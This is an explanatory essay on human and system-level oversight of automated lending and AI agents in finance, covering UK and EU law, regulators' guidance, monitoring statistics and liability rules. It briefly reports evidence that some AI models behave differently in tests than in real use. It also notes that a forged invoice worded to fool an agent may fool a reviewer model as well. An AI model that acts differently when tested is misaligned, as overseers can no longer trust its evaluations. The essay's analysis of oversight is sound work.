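Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. Article 22B restricts such decisions when they use sensitive data. Other significant decisions are generally lawful if the institution follows Article 22C by telling people about the decision, letting them respond, providing human intervention if they ask for it, and letting them contest the result. Article 22D allows ministers to specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement, so a future government could relax the test without a new Act.

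In the UK, and in the EU under the contract exception, software may refuse a borrower's application, and a person looks at it only on request. The main difference is that the EU lender must first show that automation is necessary. A regulator who isn't convinced can tell the lender to bring people back into the process, even if that slows it down. The UK has largely given up that power. The UK regulator described the change as a move to "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog.

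### What counts as meaningful involvement

If a person is meaningfully involved, the decision isn't solely automated and these safeguards don't apply. Institutions therefore have an interest in a lenient test of meaningful involvement. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published its proposed test in March 2026.

According to Inside Privacy, the draft requires the reviewer to take an active part in the decision. Reviewers should have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. Designing or building the system doesn't count as taking part, because that work happens before there is any real case to decide. The staff who set the lender's cut-offs at 9% and 15% may influence refusals more than anyone else at the company, but they haven't taken part in refusing any particular applicant.

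The draft also leaves out systems that only apply a rule a person has already set, such as accepting or declining cards by type. This could become a loophole, because a person also sets a rule like "refuse everyone above 15%", even though the 15% refers to a model's estimate rather than a plain fact like the type of card. Treating the two alike would exempt most automated lending, which is surely not what the ICO intends.

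Decisions such as freezing a bank account are serious for some people and trivial for others. If an institution can't confidently tell who is in which group, the ICO encourages it to apply the safeguards to everyone.

The ICO also has evidence that companies overestimate their own human involvement. It studied recruitment tools with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Many employers said the tools only supported human decisions, but the ICO found that there was often no meaningful human involvement and that the tools were in effect making the decisions. The employers had volunteered, so they may not be typical, and recruitment differs from lending. But lenders face the same temptation to describe automated decisions as human ones.

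The guidance still appears to be a draft. The ICO's consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) carries a notice that the previous version will remain available until the new one is final. The Information Commission took over the ICO's work on 30 September, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). In mid-November the Commission still listed its guidance on automated decisions as "forthcoming" in ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026). The draft shows lenders what the regulator is likely to expect, but the details may change, and courts will ultimately decide what the statute means.

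The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, has looked at the practical side of the question. EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) adopts four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues:

- The reviewer has a way to intervene and override the system. A loan officer whose screen offers only a "confirm" button doesn't.
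- The reviewer has the information needed to judge the decision. A default probability of 16% isn't enough without the missed payments behind it.
- The reviewer has agency, meaning that they can really use their authority.
- The reviewer has "fitting intentions", meaning that they are trying to reach a fair result and prevent harm.

An institution can easily satisfy the first two on paper and fail the others. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups, which received different levels of help. Advisers had the authority to change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to check automated demands to repay welfare benefits. Management rewarded them for the number of notices they sent, and many approved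 notices without proper review.

A bank could repeat either mistake by giving its loan officers daily targets or by making them justify their decision when they override the system but not when they accept its recommendation. The EDPS therefore recommends that an institution whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations treat the system as if it were deciding alone. This is stricter than waiting for a regulator to prove that the human review was token.

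Even these conditions don't guarantee that a reviewer will notice an error. How often reviewers do so is a question for experiments.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

The EDPS assumes that human oversight can work if institutions take enough care. Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, is more sceptical. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world and argued that most rest on an untested assumption.

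The argument is that when lawmakers worry about an algorithm, they allow it on condition that a person oversees it, but this condition gives little protection. Research suggests that people often follow an algorithm's wrong advice and override its good advice. The condition still reassures the public, which lets the agency adopt a flawed system that it would otherwise struggle to defend. When something goes wrong, the agency can also blame the employee who was supposed to be overseeing the system.

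Green would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one for that decision at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review the plan and approve it democratically. Without evidence that the oversight works, the agency couldn't rely on it to make the system acceptable.

Green's point that oversight rules help win acceptance for automation is weaker in finance, because lenders were already scoring applicants by computer before the 1995 directive. If the EU repealed Article 22, they would probably keep automating, and their customers would have fewer rights. The point is stronger for new uses, such as AI agents that approve insurance claims, where a promise of human oversight may persuade a board or a regulator to agree.

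The demand for evidence applies well to banks. Nobody votes on a lender's credit model, but a financial supervisor could ask for the evidence. For example, a lender could plant 200 wrong refusals among its officers' normal cases. If the officers corrected 120, their catch rate would be about 60%, with a margin of error of roughly 7 percentage points. The EDPS describes a similar method already used at airports, where software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images of luggage and immediately tells the screeners whether they caught them. Such a test covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant, so a good result would be little evidence that reviewers catch unexpected failures.

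Green's demand sets a stricter standard for human review. A lender whose officers failed the test couldn't claim its reviews protected applicants, and would have to improve them or automate less. But the test measures only how well officers judge what is in the file. The woman with the mixed-up file has evidence that isn't in it, which is the best argument for letting her appeal.

### Review after an appeal

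Appeals need far less review capacity because most people don't appeal. In an invented example, the lender refuses 600 of its 2,000 applicants a day, and 60 of those refusals are wrong. One in five of the wrongly refused applicants appeals, or 12 people, along with 18 of the other 540. By the earlier formula for review time, reviewers catch 60% of errors in five minutes and 75% in thirty.

| Kind of review | Cases per day | Hours per day | Wrong refusals corrected, out of 60 |
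|---|---|---|---|
| On appeal, 30 minutes each | 30 | 15 | 9 |
| Every refusal, 5 minutes each | 600 | 50 | 36 |
| Every refusal, 30 minutes each | 600 | 300 | 45 |

Reviewing only appeals takes a twentieth of the time needed to review every refusal equally thoroughly, but it leaves 51 wrong refusals in place. Better reviewers would hardly help, because even if they caught every error they saw, they would correct only 12. The other 48 wrongly refused applicants never appealed. In this example, a quick look at every refusal corrects many more errors but takes 35 more hours of work a day.

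Some people don't appeal because they don't know anything went wrong. The woman knows the lender refused her, but she may assume it had a good reason. Rijo notes that most people discover an automated decision by using their legal right to see the data a company holds about them, which requires them to suspect something first. The UK's draft guidance would help by requiring information about the specific decision, not just a general privacy notice, according to Slaughter and May, another law firm. Other people suspect a mistake but lack the time or confidence to argue with a bank. If these people are also more likely to have incomplete or unusual credit files, appeals will correct the fewest errors in the group for which the model makes the most errors.

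The lender could make appealing easier, for example with a button in the refusal message. If that tripled the number of appeals from both groups, reviewers would correct 27 wrong refusals instead of 9, but would need 45 hours a day instead of 15. The lender therefore saves money by keeping appeals difficult, and a low number of appeals is poor evidence that its decisions are good.

An applicant who cannot resolve a dispute with the lender can complain to a regulator, but regulators also have limited capacity to review complaints. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reports that critics accused the ICO of "ignoring" thousands of data protection complaints.

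Appeals can also come too late. If the lender reverses its refusal after three weeks, the seller may already have found another buyer, just as Uber's drivers couldn't get back the working days they had lost. For loans, a simple remedy is to send the applicant a provisional refusal with reasons and allow a week to respond before the decision becomes final. That would still miss people who don't respond, but those who did would reach a person before the harm was done.

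## The view that oversight should move from single cases to the whole system

A mortgage lender can give a refused applicant a week to respond before its decision becomes final. A similar wait wouldn't work for an AI agent that restocks a customer's fridge, because the customer uses it to avoid approving each purchase. Many supervisors and firms therefore want people to oversee the system as a whole, by testing it, limiting what it can do, monitoring its aggregate results and switching it off when it fails.

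Overseeing the whole system saves money, and it also reveals patterns that don't show up in single cases. An analyst with a month's totals can see a 3-point gap in approval rates that a loan officer reading one file can't. But the same analyst would miss an individual error, such as a stranger's debts in one woman's credit file.

### The case from central banks and firms

The clearest official statement is a June 2026 speech, *Agents of change*. Breeden (2026) said that regulators had not written their rules with autonomous agents in mind, and that it was "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a human in the loop for everything an agent does. A bank could agree with this and still have a person review every mortgage refusal, so the disagreement is about which actions are important enough for human review.

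Besides volume, Breeden is concerned that trading agents at different firms could make a fall in the market much worse by responding to the same event in the same way. A reviewer at one firm would see only that firm's orders, so Breeden asks whether the authorities can observe and contain the agents' combined behaviour. The Bank of England, the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements are experimenting with simulated markets to learn which features of an agent's design make it trade the same way as other agents.

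Firms had made a similar case to the Bank of England a few months earlier, when it held separate roundtables in late 2025 for smaller and UK-focused banks, global banks, and insurers. According to the Bank's summary, several participants said that their usual way of validating models, which depends on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs, could not continue as generative AI and agents spread. Participants also questioned the use of a human in the loop, and several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails around outcomes.

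These firms would save money if regulators agreed, and the summary doesn't name them or give the number that held each view. Their complaint still has merit. A validator can test a credit model with 20 inputs by raising an applicant's income and checking whether the score improves, but this is much harder with a language model that reads whole documents.

Guardrails around outcomes work best where the bank learns the outcomes, as a card issuer does from disputed payments. A lender sees repayment only on the loans it approves, a problem known as selective labels. If it stopped trying to understand its model and watched outcomes instead, it would know least about the applications it refused.

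Breeden said agents may need more sophisticated governance and accountability. The Bank and the FCA are exploring what that could mean through their AI Consortium, a group of experts from finance, technology companies and universities.

### Five levels of autonomy

The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), led by the FCA executive director Sheldon Mills, predicts that AI will not only assist people but also recommend actions, start transactions and carry out decisions within agreed limits. How much is left for people to do depends on how far this goes. Feng, McDonald and Zhang, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), proposed five levels of autonomy, each named after the person's role:

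- **Operator:** The person does the work and asks the AI for help, as when an underwriter has it summarise a file.
- **Collaborator:** The person and the AI share the work, and either can take over a step.
- **Consultant:** The AI leads and asks the person for advice or preferences.
- **Approver:** The AI works alone but stops for permission in risky or specified situations, such as a payment above £1,000.
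- **Observer:** The AI does everything, and the person can watch it and switch it off.

People can still review individual cases at the approver level, but at the observer level they have to rely on system-level oversight. Only 2% of firms in the British survey had agents with broad autonomy, so system-level oversight of agents is still mostly a plan. Fraud scoring, however, has operated at roughly the observer level for years.

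The levels describe what the person does and give little indication of how much harm a mistake could cause. Someone who observes an agent buying groceries may have less to worry about than someone who approves an agent's mortgage refusals. An institution can also drift from one level to the next without deciding to. An approver who receives 1,500 requests in a seven-hour day has about 17 seconds for each, and is in practice an observer.

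One remedy, suggested in 2024 by Michael Hsu, then the acting head of the US national bank regulator, is to require a deliberate decision at each step. ABA Banking Journal's *Hsu* (2024) reports that he compared AI with electronic trading, where software first supplied information, then assisted traders and finally executed trades itself. Hsu wanted banks to put clear controls between these stages.

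The Mills Review also recommends that the FCA monitor the move to autonomous models, adapt its rules and use AI agents in its own supervision. The recommendations are for the FCA's board to consider, so firms do not have to follow them yet.

### Testing before release

Before releasing a system, a bank can run it on thousands of past cases and compare the results with what happened. It can also run the new system alongside the old one for a few weeks without letting it affect customers. These tests are good at finding coding errors, poor accuracy and unequal treatment of groups that the bank can identify, but they often miss rare failures. As explained earlier, ruling out a fault that affects 1 decision in 100,000 takes about 300,000 cases without a failure.

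Agents are harder to test than scores because they take many steps. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and makes its mistakes independently. The chance that it completes a 20-step task without an error is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. A bank that tested only the individual steps could badly overestimate how often the agent completes the whole task correctly, which is a good argument for testing the whole system. The bank may also have to repeat each test, because an agent can respond differently to the same request.

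Even a thorough test may not predict how an agent will behave in use. Breeden points to evidence that some AI models behave differently in tests than in real situations. And no test before release can detect later changes, such as a recession or a new kind of fraud.

### Limits and automatic stops

Payment limits restrict the damage from an error without having to detect it. Suppose a company lets an agent pay suppliers' invoices, up to £5,000 each and no more than 20 an hour. If the agent goes wrong and staff take three hours to notice, the company can lose at most £5,000 × 20 × 3 = £300,000. Ordinary code outside the agent enforces the limits, so they still hold when the agent misunderstands an instruction.

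Limits are probably the best protection against failures that nobody has imagined, because the company doesn't need to predict what will go wrong to set them. But a fraudster who knows about the £5,000 limit can send a forged invoice for £4,900. Limits on money also don't help people whose applications the software wrongly refuses, since a refusal moves no money.

An automatic stop switches off or slows down a system when some measure crosses a threshold. It helps when a faulty feed is causing hundreds of errors a minute and nobody is watching. But the bank has to decide what will replace the system. In the earlier card example, the fraud score blocked 700 fraudulent payments a day, worth £80 each, so switching it off for an hour would let through about £2,300 of extra fraud. If a broken score were declining 10% of the bank's million daily payments, it would turn away more than 4,000 shoppers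 an hour. The bank should clearly switch it off in that case. If the fault affected only 0.1% of payments, or about 40 shoppers an hour, the bank might do better to leave the score on while engineers looked for the cause.

Stopping the agents at one trading firm does little about agents at other firms. Breeden raises the possibility of market-wide guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or halt trading if faulty AI models caused a crash. Their designers would need a way to tell a crash caused by faulty models from one caused by bad news, or would have to accept that the guardrails would sometimes halt trading when prices were falling for good reasons.

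### Monitoring for drift

A model can become less accurate even if nobody changes it, because its customers or their circumstances change. Analysts call this drift. The quickest way to look for it is to compare today's applicants with those the lender used to build the model. A common measure is the population stability index:

PSI = Σ (*aᵢ* − *eᵢ*) ln(*aᵢ*/*eᵢ*)

Here *eᵢ* is the share of the original applicants in score band *i*, and *aᵢ* is the share today. Suppose 20% of the original applicants had low scores, 60% had medium scores and 20% had high scores. Today the shares are 30%, 55% and 15%. The three bands contribute 0.041, 0.004 and 0.014, so the index is about 0.06. By a common rule of thumb, a lender can ignore values below 0.1 and should investigate those above 0.25. A lender following this rule could ignore the change, even though the share of applicants with low scores has risen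 by half.

The index also measures only who is applying. If the same kinds of people start to default more often because mortgage rates have gone up, the index stays at zero. The lender finds out when borrowers miss payments, which may be a year after it approved the loans. Card fraud shows up faster, usually within weeks.

Monitoring requires no new technology, but only about half of the firms in the British survey reported doing it continuously. A firm that wants to replace case review with system-level oversight should at least have monitoring in place first.

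### A shift that only the total shows

In an invented example, a lender's software normally refuses 30% of its 2,000 daily applicants, or 600 people. If the applications are independent, the standard deviation, which measures how much the daily number of refusals varies by chance, is √(2,000 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 20.5. The lender sets an alarm at 662 refusals, three standard deviations above normal. Chance alone would trigger it about once every two years.

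One Monday a credit reference agency changes the format of its data, and the lender's software starts reading every account as slightly newer than it is. This raises each applicant's estimated chance of default by about one percentage point. People who should be at 14.5% are now at 15.5%, just over the cut-off for automatic refusal, and refusals rise to about 680 a day.

A loan officer who opened one of these files would see fairly new accounts and a score consistent with them, and could not spot the error without the true dates. The alarm, however, has about an 81% chance of going off on the first day and a 96% chance by the end of the second. By then the fault has caused about 160 extra refusals. Once the lender finds the cause, it can correct the dates, rescore those applicants and write to them.

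The alarm doesn't identify the cause. An advertisement that attracted riskier applicants could produce the same rise, and the lender would then be right to refuse more people. Real applicants also vary by weekday and season, so a lender would have to adjust for this or accept more false alarms.

Smaller shifts take longer to find. If the lender adds up refusals over several days, a shift of size *δ* in the refusal rate *p* reaches three standard deviations after about this many applications:

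*n* = 9*p*(1 − *p*)/*δ*²

For a shift of 4 percentage points, *n* is about 1,200, which is less than a day's applications. For a shift of 1 point, it is about 19,000, or nine and a half days' worth. A shift half as large takes four times as long to detect.

### Harm that the total hides

Suppose that 20 of the 2,000 daily applicants have recently arrived from abroad and supply a credit record from their old country. The software normally refuses 30% of them too, or six a day. After an update, it no longer reads foreign records, so it treats these people as having no credit history and starts refusing 12 a day.

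For the newcomers, the refusal rate has doubled. For the lender, total refusals have gone from 600 to 606, which is well within the normal variation. How long the fault lasts depends on what the lender is watching:

| Alarm | Typical time until it goes off | Extra refusals by then |
|---|---|---|
| Daily refusals, all applicants | more than nine months | about 1,700 |
| Refusals added up over time, all applicants | about 15 weeks | about 630 |
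| Daily refusals, newcomers only | two or three days | about 15 |

If the same update also prevented ten wrong refusals a day for other applicants, total refusals would fall to 596. The lender's managers would see fewer refusals and might consider the update a success.

An alarm for newcomers works very well, but the lender would have to think of newcomers before the fault occurred. It could set separate alarms for 500 groups in the hope of including the right one. But with the same three-standard-deviation threshold, chance alone would set off about two false alarms every three days, and staff might start ignoring them. Lenders also can't monitor some groups directly, because they often don't record characteristics such as race.

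In this case a human reviewer has the advantage. A loan officer who opened one of the newcomers' files would find a foreign credit record attached to an application that supposedly had no credit history. A single appeal might expose the fault if the person handling it reported the problem to an engineer. A lender that closed its appeals team because its totals looked healthy would lose its best chance of finding this kind of error.

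### Second models and automated reviewers

An institution can also run a second model on every case and have people review only the cases where the two models disagree. Suppose each model makes 20 wrong decisions a day on the lender's 2,000 applications. If they never make the same mistake, they disagree on 40 cases, and two or three hours of human review covers all the errors. If they share 10 of their mistakes, they disagree on only 20 cases. This halves the reviewers' work, but 10 wrong decisions a day go through unreviewed because both models agree on them.

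When two models rarely disagree, it can mean that both are good or that both are wrong in the same way, because models trained on the same past loans are missing the same information about refused applicants. A second model is more useful if it uses different data, such as bank transactions instead of a credit reference agency's file, though this may cost more and raise privacy concerns.

Automated reviewers also examine the reasons for a decision. For example, an AI system might read an agent's action log and check that each payment matches an invoice and a delivery. It can review far more cases than people can, and it doesn't get tired.

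False alarms can still overwhelm the staff. The financial group in the earlier example makes 10 million decisions a day, of which 10,000 are wrong. If an automated reviewer flagged 80% of the wrong decisions and only 1% of the correct ones, it would raise 8,000 true alarms and 99,900 false ones, so about 7% of flagged decisions would be wrong. Checking all the flags at five minutes each would take nearly 1,300 people, and the group has 100. The group could let the automated reviewer reverse decisions by itself, but the reviewer would then be another automated decision-maker that someone has to oversee.

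The reviewer also misses 2,000 errors. A second automated reviewer with the same 80% catch rate would reduce these to 400 if its mistakes were independent of the first reviewer's. But if 1,500 of the missed errors came from false records that both reviewers rely on, the second would catch only 400 of the other 500, leaving 1,600 errors.

Two reviewers built on the same language model are especially likely to make the same errors, and so are a reviewer and the agent it checks if they share a model. If a fraudster finds wording that makes the agent accept a forged invoice, the same wording may well work on the reviewer. Institutions should therefore measure how often both fail on the same case, for instance by planting forged invoices, instead of multiplying their separate error rates.

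### Model risk guidance in the United States

American banks have long used model risk management, the practice of testing, documenting, monitoring and challenging the models they rely on. In April 2026 regulators replaced their main guidance on it, which dated from 2011. The Federal Reserve issued the new version as SR 26-2, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it as Bulletin 2026-13.

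The guidance covers how banks develop, use, validate, monitor and govern models, including models they buy from other companies (OCC, 2026). It replaces a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models. The OCC expects the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

A bank that scores loan applicants with a conventional statistical model has detailed guidance on how to check it. If the bank replaced that model with an AI agent, the guidance would no longer cover it, even though the agent's behaviour is much harder to predict. An opinion article in American Banker argues that examiners will still ask how banks monitor, test and challenge such systems, so banks need to work out their own answers.

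### The OCC's "super intelligence" framework

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence*, a framework for its examiners. Following a recent executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for everything that American law previously called artificial intelligence, together with its "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The term therefore covers even an assistant that drafts internal emails, which makes the title misleading, because "superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than people. The OCC also discloses that it used AI to help write the framework, and that a person reviewed, edited and approved the text.

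The framework covers both a human in the loop and a human on the loop. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), describes the person on the loop as having both the authority and the "practical ability" to intervene. A supervisor who needs ten minutes to reach the off switch lacks that practical ability when an agent makes irreversible payments in seconds.

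Banks can adjust human involvement to features of each use, such as the possible consequences, the system's autonomy, whether the bank can reverse the action, and the operating volume. Volume is the most debatable of these. An agent that makes 50,000 payments a day can do more damage than one that makes 50, which is a reason for closer control. But a bank could argue that people should be less involved because nobody can review 50,000 payments a day. Defenders of case review would object that the bank chose that volume itself.

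The framework also includes a method for sorting uses into risk tiers, which the OCC offers as an illustration. A bank may assign a tier based more on the consequences of failure, how much power to act it has delegated and how much human oversight there is than on how advanced the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-following agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. Higher-consequence uses may call for less autonomy, more direct human oversight and more independent testing. This method improves on ranking uses by autonomy alone because it takes harm into account.

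Counting human oversight when choosing the tier can leave a system with controls that are too weak, though. Suppose a bank puts a payment agent in a low tier because a clerk approves every payment, but the clerk has only the 17 seconds per request calculated above. The approvals are mostly a formality, yet the bank can use the low tier to justify weaker controls elsewhere. It could avoid this by first choosing a tier as if there were no clerk, then lowering it only if tests showed that the clerk caught errors.

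Morrison Foerster reports that banks may monitor both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. An alarm on total refusals covers only the average, so a bank following this advice would also need something like the separate alarm for newcomers. For more consequential uses, a bank may also test in advance how it would detect a failure, suspend the system and keep serving customers.

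Nearly all of this is optional. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. Under a standing OCC rule, examiners may not formally criticise a bank for failing to comply with guidance, although they may cite guidance as an example of sound practice. Banks will probably read the framework closely anyway, since they can learn from it what examiners are likely to ask.

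### Better Markets' criticism

Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticized the framework on 23 November. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) sets out three of the group's objections.

The group mainly complains that the framework ignores the risk of AI rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason. Evan LeFlore, who directs its AI work, asked how a bank could call its processes "credible" if it couldn't explain a refusal. The OCC can partly answer this complaint, because other laws already require banks to give reasons. FinRegLab (2026), a research organisation that studies financial technology, notes that US lenders must give refused applicants specific and accurate principal reasons, even if a machine-learning model made the decision. It also describes how lenders can check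 whether their methods of explaining a model are reliable.

But LeFlore's question exposes a weakness in the argument firms made at the Bank of England's roundtables. If a bank can no longer trace how a complex model gets from inputs to outputs, it can't use the model's overall results to explain to an applicant why she was refused. An American lender in that position would have to use a simpler model for credit decisions or find a reliable way to explain the complex one.

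Phillip Basil, also of Better Markets, said that the framework leaves out the basic principle of bank supervision that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for their bank's risks. The framework does mention boards and senior managers, but according to Morrison Foerster, it provides that they "may" identify accountable executives and assign responsibilities. That is much weaker than stating that they are responsible, so the criticism seems fair.

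Basil also called the framework inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk, and the text supports that criticism. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category and doesn't require banks to define a separate risk appetite (the amount of risk a board is willing to take) for it. Yet the governance section suggests that boards may set a risk appetite for "super intelligence". This affects the controls because a board that has set a limit on AI errors can compare the monthly totals with it. Without a limit, a bank might count an agent's mistakes partly as credit losses and partly as operational losses and never add them up.

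In August, Better Markets (2026) told Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee that AI in finance was above all a question of who benefits, who pays and who is accountable. In November, it called for independent audits of lending models and a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI. The audits would be a form of system-level oversight, while the explanations would help individual applicants challenge mistakes.

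### The Financial Stability Board's consultation

On 10 June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, opened a consultation on sound practices for adopting AI. The FSB can't impose rules, but national regulators often build on its work. The firms at the Bank's roundtables wanted more international consistency.

In its response, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance and certification for AI agents, asked the FSB to include examples of an evidence package for high-risk uses in its final report. The package could list the system's approved limits, the versions of its models and other components, its data sources, its permissions and the points at which a person must approve an action. The company also wants outside assessors to examine some systems, including those that have substantial autonomy or share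 suppliers with many others. It could profit from such assessments, so its view of when they are necessary deserves some caution.

The records would be useful no matter who examined them. When the lender's alarm went off at 662 refusals, its engineers would have had to work out whether the applicants, the model or the data had changed. A dated list of versions and data sources would have shown them that the credit reference agency had changed its format on Monday morning.

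## The view that institutions should pay for the risk that remains

In the earlier example, the lender with the best alarm still refused about 15 extra newcomers before it noticed the fault. The customer who paid a deposit to a fraudster posing as a builder lost her money, and neither the bank's software nor a reviewer could have recognised the payment as fraud. Better controls would reduce such losses but not end them, and somebody has to bear the losses that remain.

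Under negligence, the customer bears the remaining loss, because the bank is liable only for harm that reasonable care would have prevented. Strict liability would make the bank pay for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. The case for strict liability is that the party that chooses how many decisions to make should pay for harm that no affordable check can remove.

### The cheapest cost avoider

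In 1970 the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should place the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid it most cheaply, the "cheapest cost avoider". In a negligence case, a court must decide whether a precaution was worth its price. Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972) proposed in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* that the court ask only which party is better placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the result. That party then pays for the accidents and decides which precautions to take.

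For most automated decisions, the institution is the party best able to reduce the risk. It can measure its error rate, change its thresholds and stop the software, whereas a customer sees only one decision. But when a fraudster poses as a builder, only the customer has met him, and only the supplier of a fraud score can rebuild it.

The test can also point to several parties at once. Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi (2016), in *Sharing Residual Liability*, break it into separate questions, such as who can reduce the risk most cheaply, who can cut back the activity most cheaply, and who can best bear a loss. A bank can bear a £5,000 loss more easily than its customer, but the website that carried the builder's advertisement might have prevented the fraud for less than either. Carbonara and colleagues find that when both sides have been careful, splitting the loss can work better than putting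 it all on one side. The seventeenth-century jurists Grotius and Pufendorf had already favoured splitting such losses because they thought it fairer.

| Who bears the loss | What that party can do about it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Take care, report errors, appeal | Sees one decision, and a single loss may be ruinous |
| Institution | Change thresholds, volume and staffing | May raise prices or stop serving some people |
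| Model supplier | Repair the model for all its clients at once | Doesn't control how clients use it, and may be too small to pay |
| Insurer | Spread the loss and charge riskier firms more | May exclude AI, or leave the institution less careful |
| Public | Spread the loss over all taxpayers | Weakens everyone else's reason to prevent it |

### Levels of activity

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) explains why it matters who pays for accidents that happen despite reasonable care. A careful driver can still hit a pedestrian, and every extra mile adds to that risk. Under negligence, the careful driver owes nothing for such an accident, so he considers only the benefits of each trip and drives too much. Under strict liability, he expects to pay for accidents and makes only the trips whose benefits outweigh that expected cost.

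Economists distinguish the activity level, such as the number of miles driven, from the care taken on each mile. A lender's activity level is the number of decisions its software makes, and under a negligence rule the lender has no reason to consider the harm that each extra decision may do.

A court could in theory treat excessive volume as a form of carelessness. Carbonara and colleagues explain that courts rarely do so because activity levels are often hard to establish, and whether they were worthwhile is even harder to judge. Activity levels are easier to establish in finance because software logs every decision. But a judge would still have to work out what each decision was worth to the lender and its customers, a calculation that strict liability leaves to the lender.

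How much the rule matters depends on what the victims know. In Shavell's example of food poisoning, diners who knew the risk at every restaurant would avoid the dirty ones, so restaurants would have to be clean whatever the law on liability. If diners know only the average risk, a restaurant that spends more on hygiene can't charge more for its meals, so it has little reason to spend more. Bank customers are probably closer to the second case, since they can't easily compare how often different banks wrongly freeze accounts. The woman with the mixed-up credit file is in a weaker position still, because she never chose the credit reference agency, just as a pedestrian doesn't choose which drivers are on the road.

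Shavell's model ignores legal costs, which may be large. It also implies that when both sides can affect the number of accidents, no liability rule based on care and harm gives both the right incentives, because that would require each to bear the whole loss. A customer who expects a full refund has less reason to be careful with payments.

American courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, Shavell (2019) argues that courts should drop the requirement that an activity be uncommon, because common activities can be just as dangerous. Automated lending is so common that it would clearly not qualify for strict liability under the present test.

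Another argument for this view rests on fairness and doesn't rely on incentives. The legal scholar Keating (2001) argues that accident law is mainly about sharing the burdens and benefits of risky activities fairly, and concludes that strict liability is preferable, other things being equal. On this view, it is unfair for a bank to keep the savings from automation while a few customers bear the losses from its errors.

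### An easy segment and a hard one

Suppose a firm's software makes 900,000 decisions a year about customers with long, clear records and 100,000 about customers with short or confusing ones (the figures are invented). Each decision earns the firm £2 after costs, not counting harm to customers. With reasonable care, the expected harm is £0.20 per decision for customers with clear records and £3 for the others. The only check that would remove the £3 of expected harm costs £4 per decision, so a court would not call the firm careless for leaving it out.

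| | Negligence: firm runs both segments | Strict liability: firm runs only the easy one |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's earnings before compensation | £2,000,000 | £1,800,000 |
| Harm to customers | £480,000 | £180,000 |
| Compensation the firm pays | £0 | £180,000 |
| Earnings minus harm | £1,520,000 | £1,620,000 |

Under negligence, the firm earns £200,000 from the hard segment and its customers lose £300,000. Under strict liability, the firm would lose £1 on each hard decision, so it would stop making them. It would keep making the easy decisions, which would still earn it £1.80 each after compensation.

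The firm also has a continuing reason to look for better checks. If an engineer found one that cost £1 and cut the harm in the hard segment from £3 to £0.50, the firm could reopen that segment and earn £0.50 a decision. Under a negligence rule, the firm would gain from adopting the check only if a court was likely to learn of the check and require it.

In the table, the £2 is the whole value of a decision, but customers often gain from a service too. Suppose those in the hard segment would pay up to £1.50 more if the firm compensated them for errors. The firm could then raise its fee by between £1 and £1.50 and keep the segment open, and both sides would be better off than if it closed. Strict liability therefore closes only business that is worth less than its full cost, provided that the firm can charge the people who benefit and actually pays for the harm.

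### Britain's refunds for fraud victims

Since October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to refund most victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a fraudster tricks someone into sending money. The payment to the false builder is a typical case. The bank owes the refund even if it did everything reasonable to stop the payment, so the scheme comes close to strict liability. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, sets out the terms:

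- The victim's bank normally has to pay within five business days, and the bank that received the money bears half the cost.
- The compulsory refund stops at £85,000 per claim, though banks may pay more.
- The victim's bank may deduct up to £100.
- It may refuse a customer who took too little care, for example by disregarding relevant warnings. It can't use this exception, or the deduction, against customers whose vulnerability made it materially harder to protect themselves.
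- The scheme leaves out international payments, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, most transfers between a customer's own accounts, and ordinary disputes with sellers.

A customer who lost £5,000 to the false builder would get at least £4,900 back, and each bank would pay £2,450 of that. Someone who lost £100,000 could still lose £15,000 or more. The Payment Systems Regulator had first planned a cap of £415,000. When it proposed the lower cap in *Faster Payments APP scams* (2024), it was also examining whether large claims could strain firms' finances.

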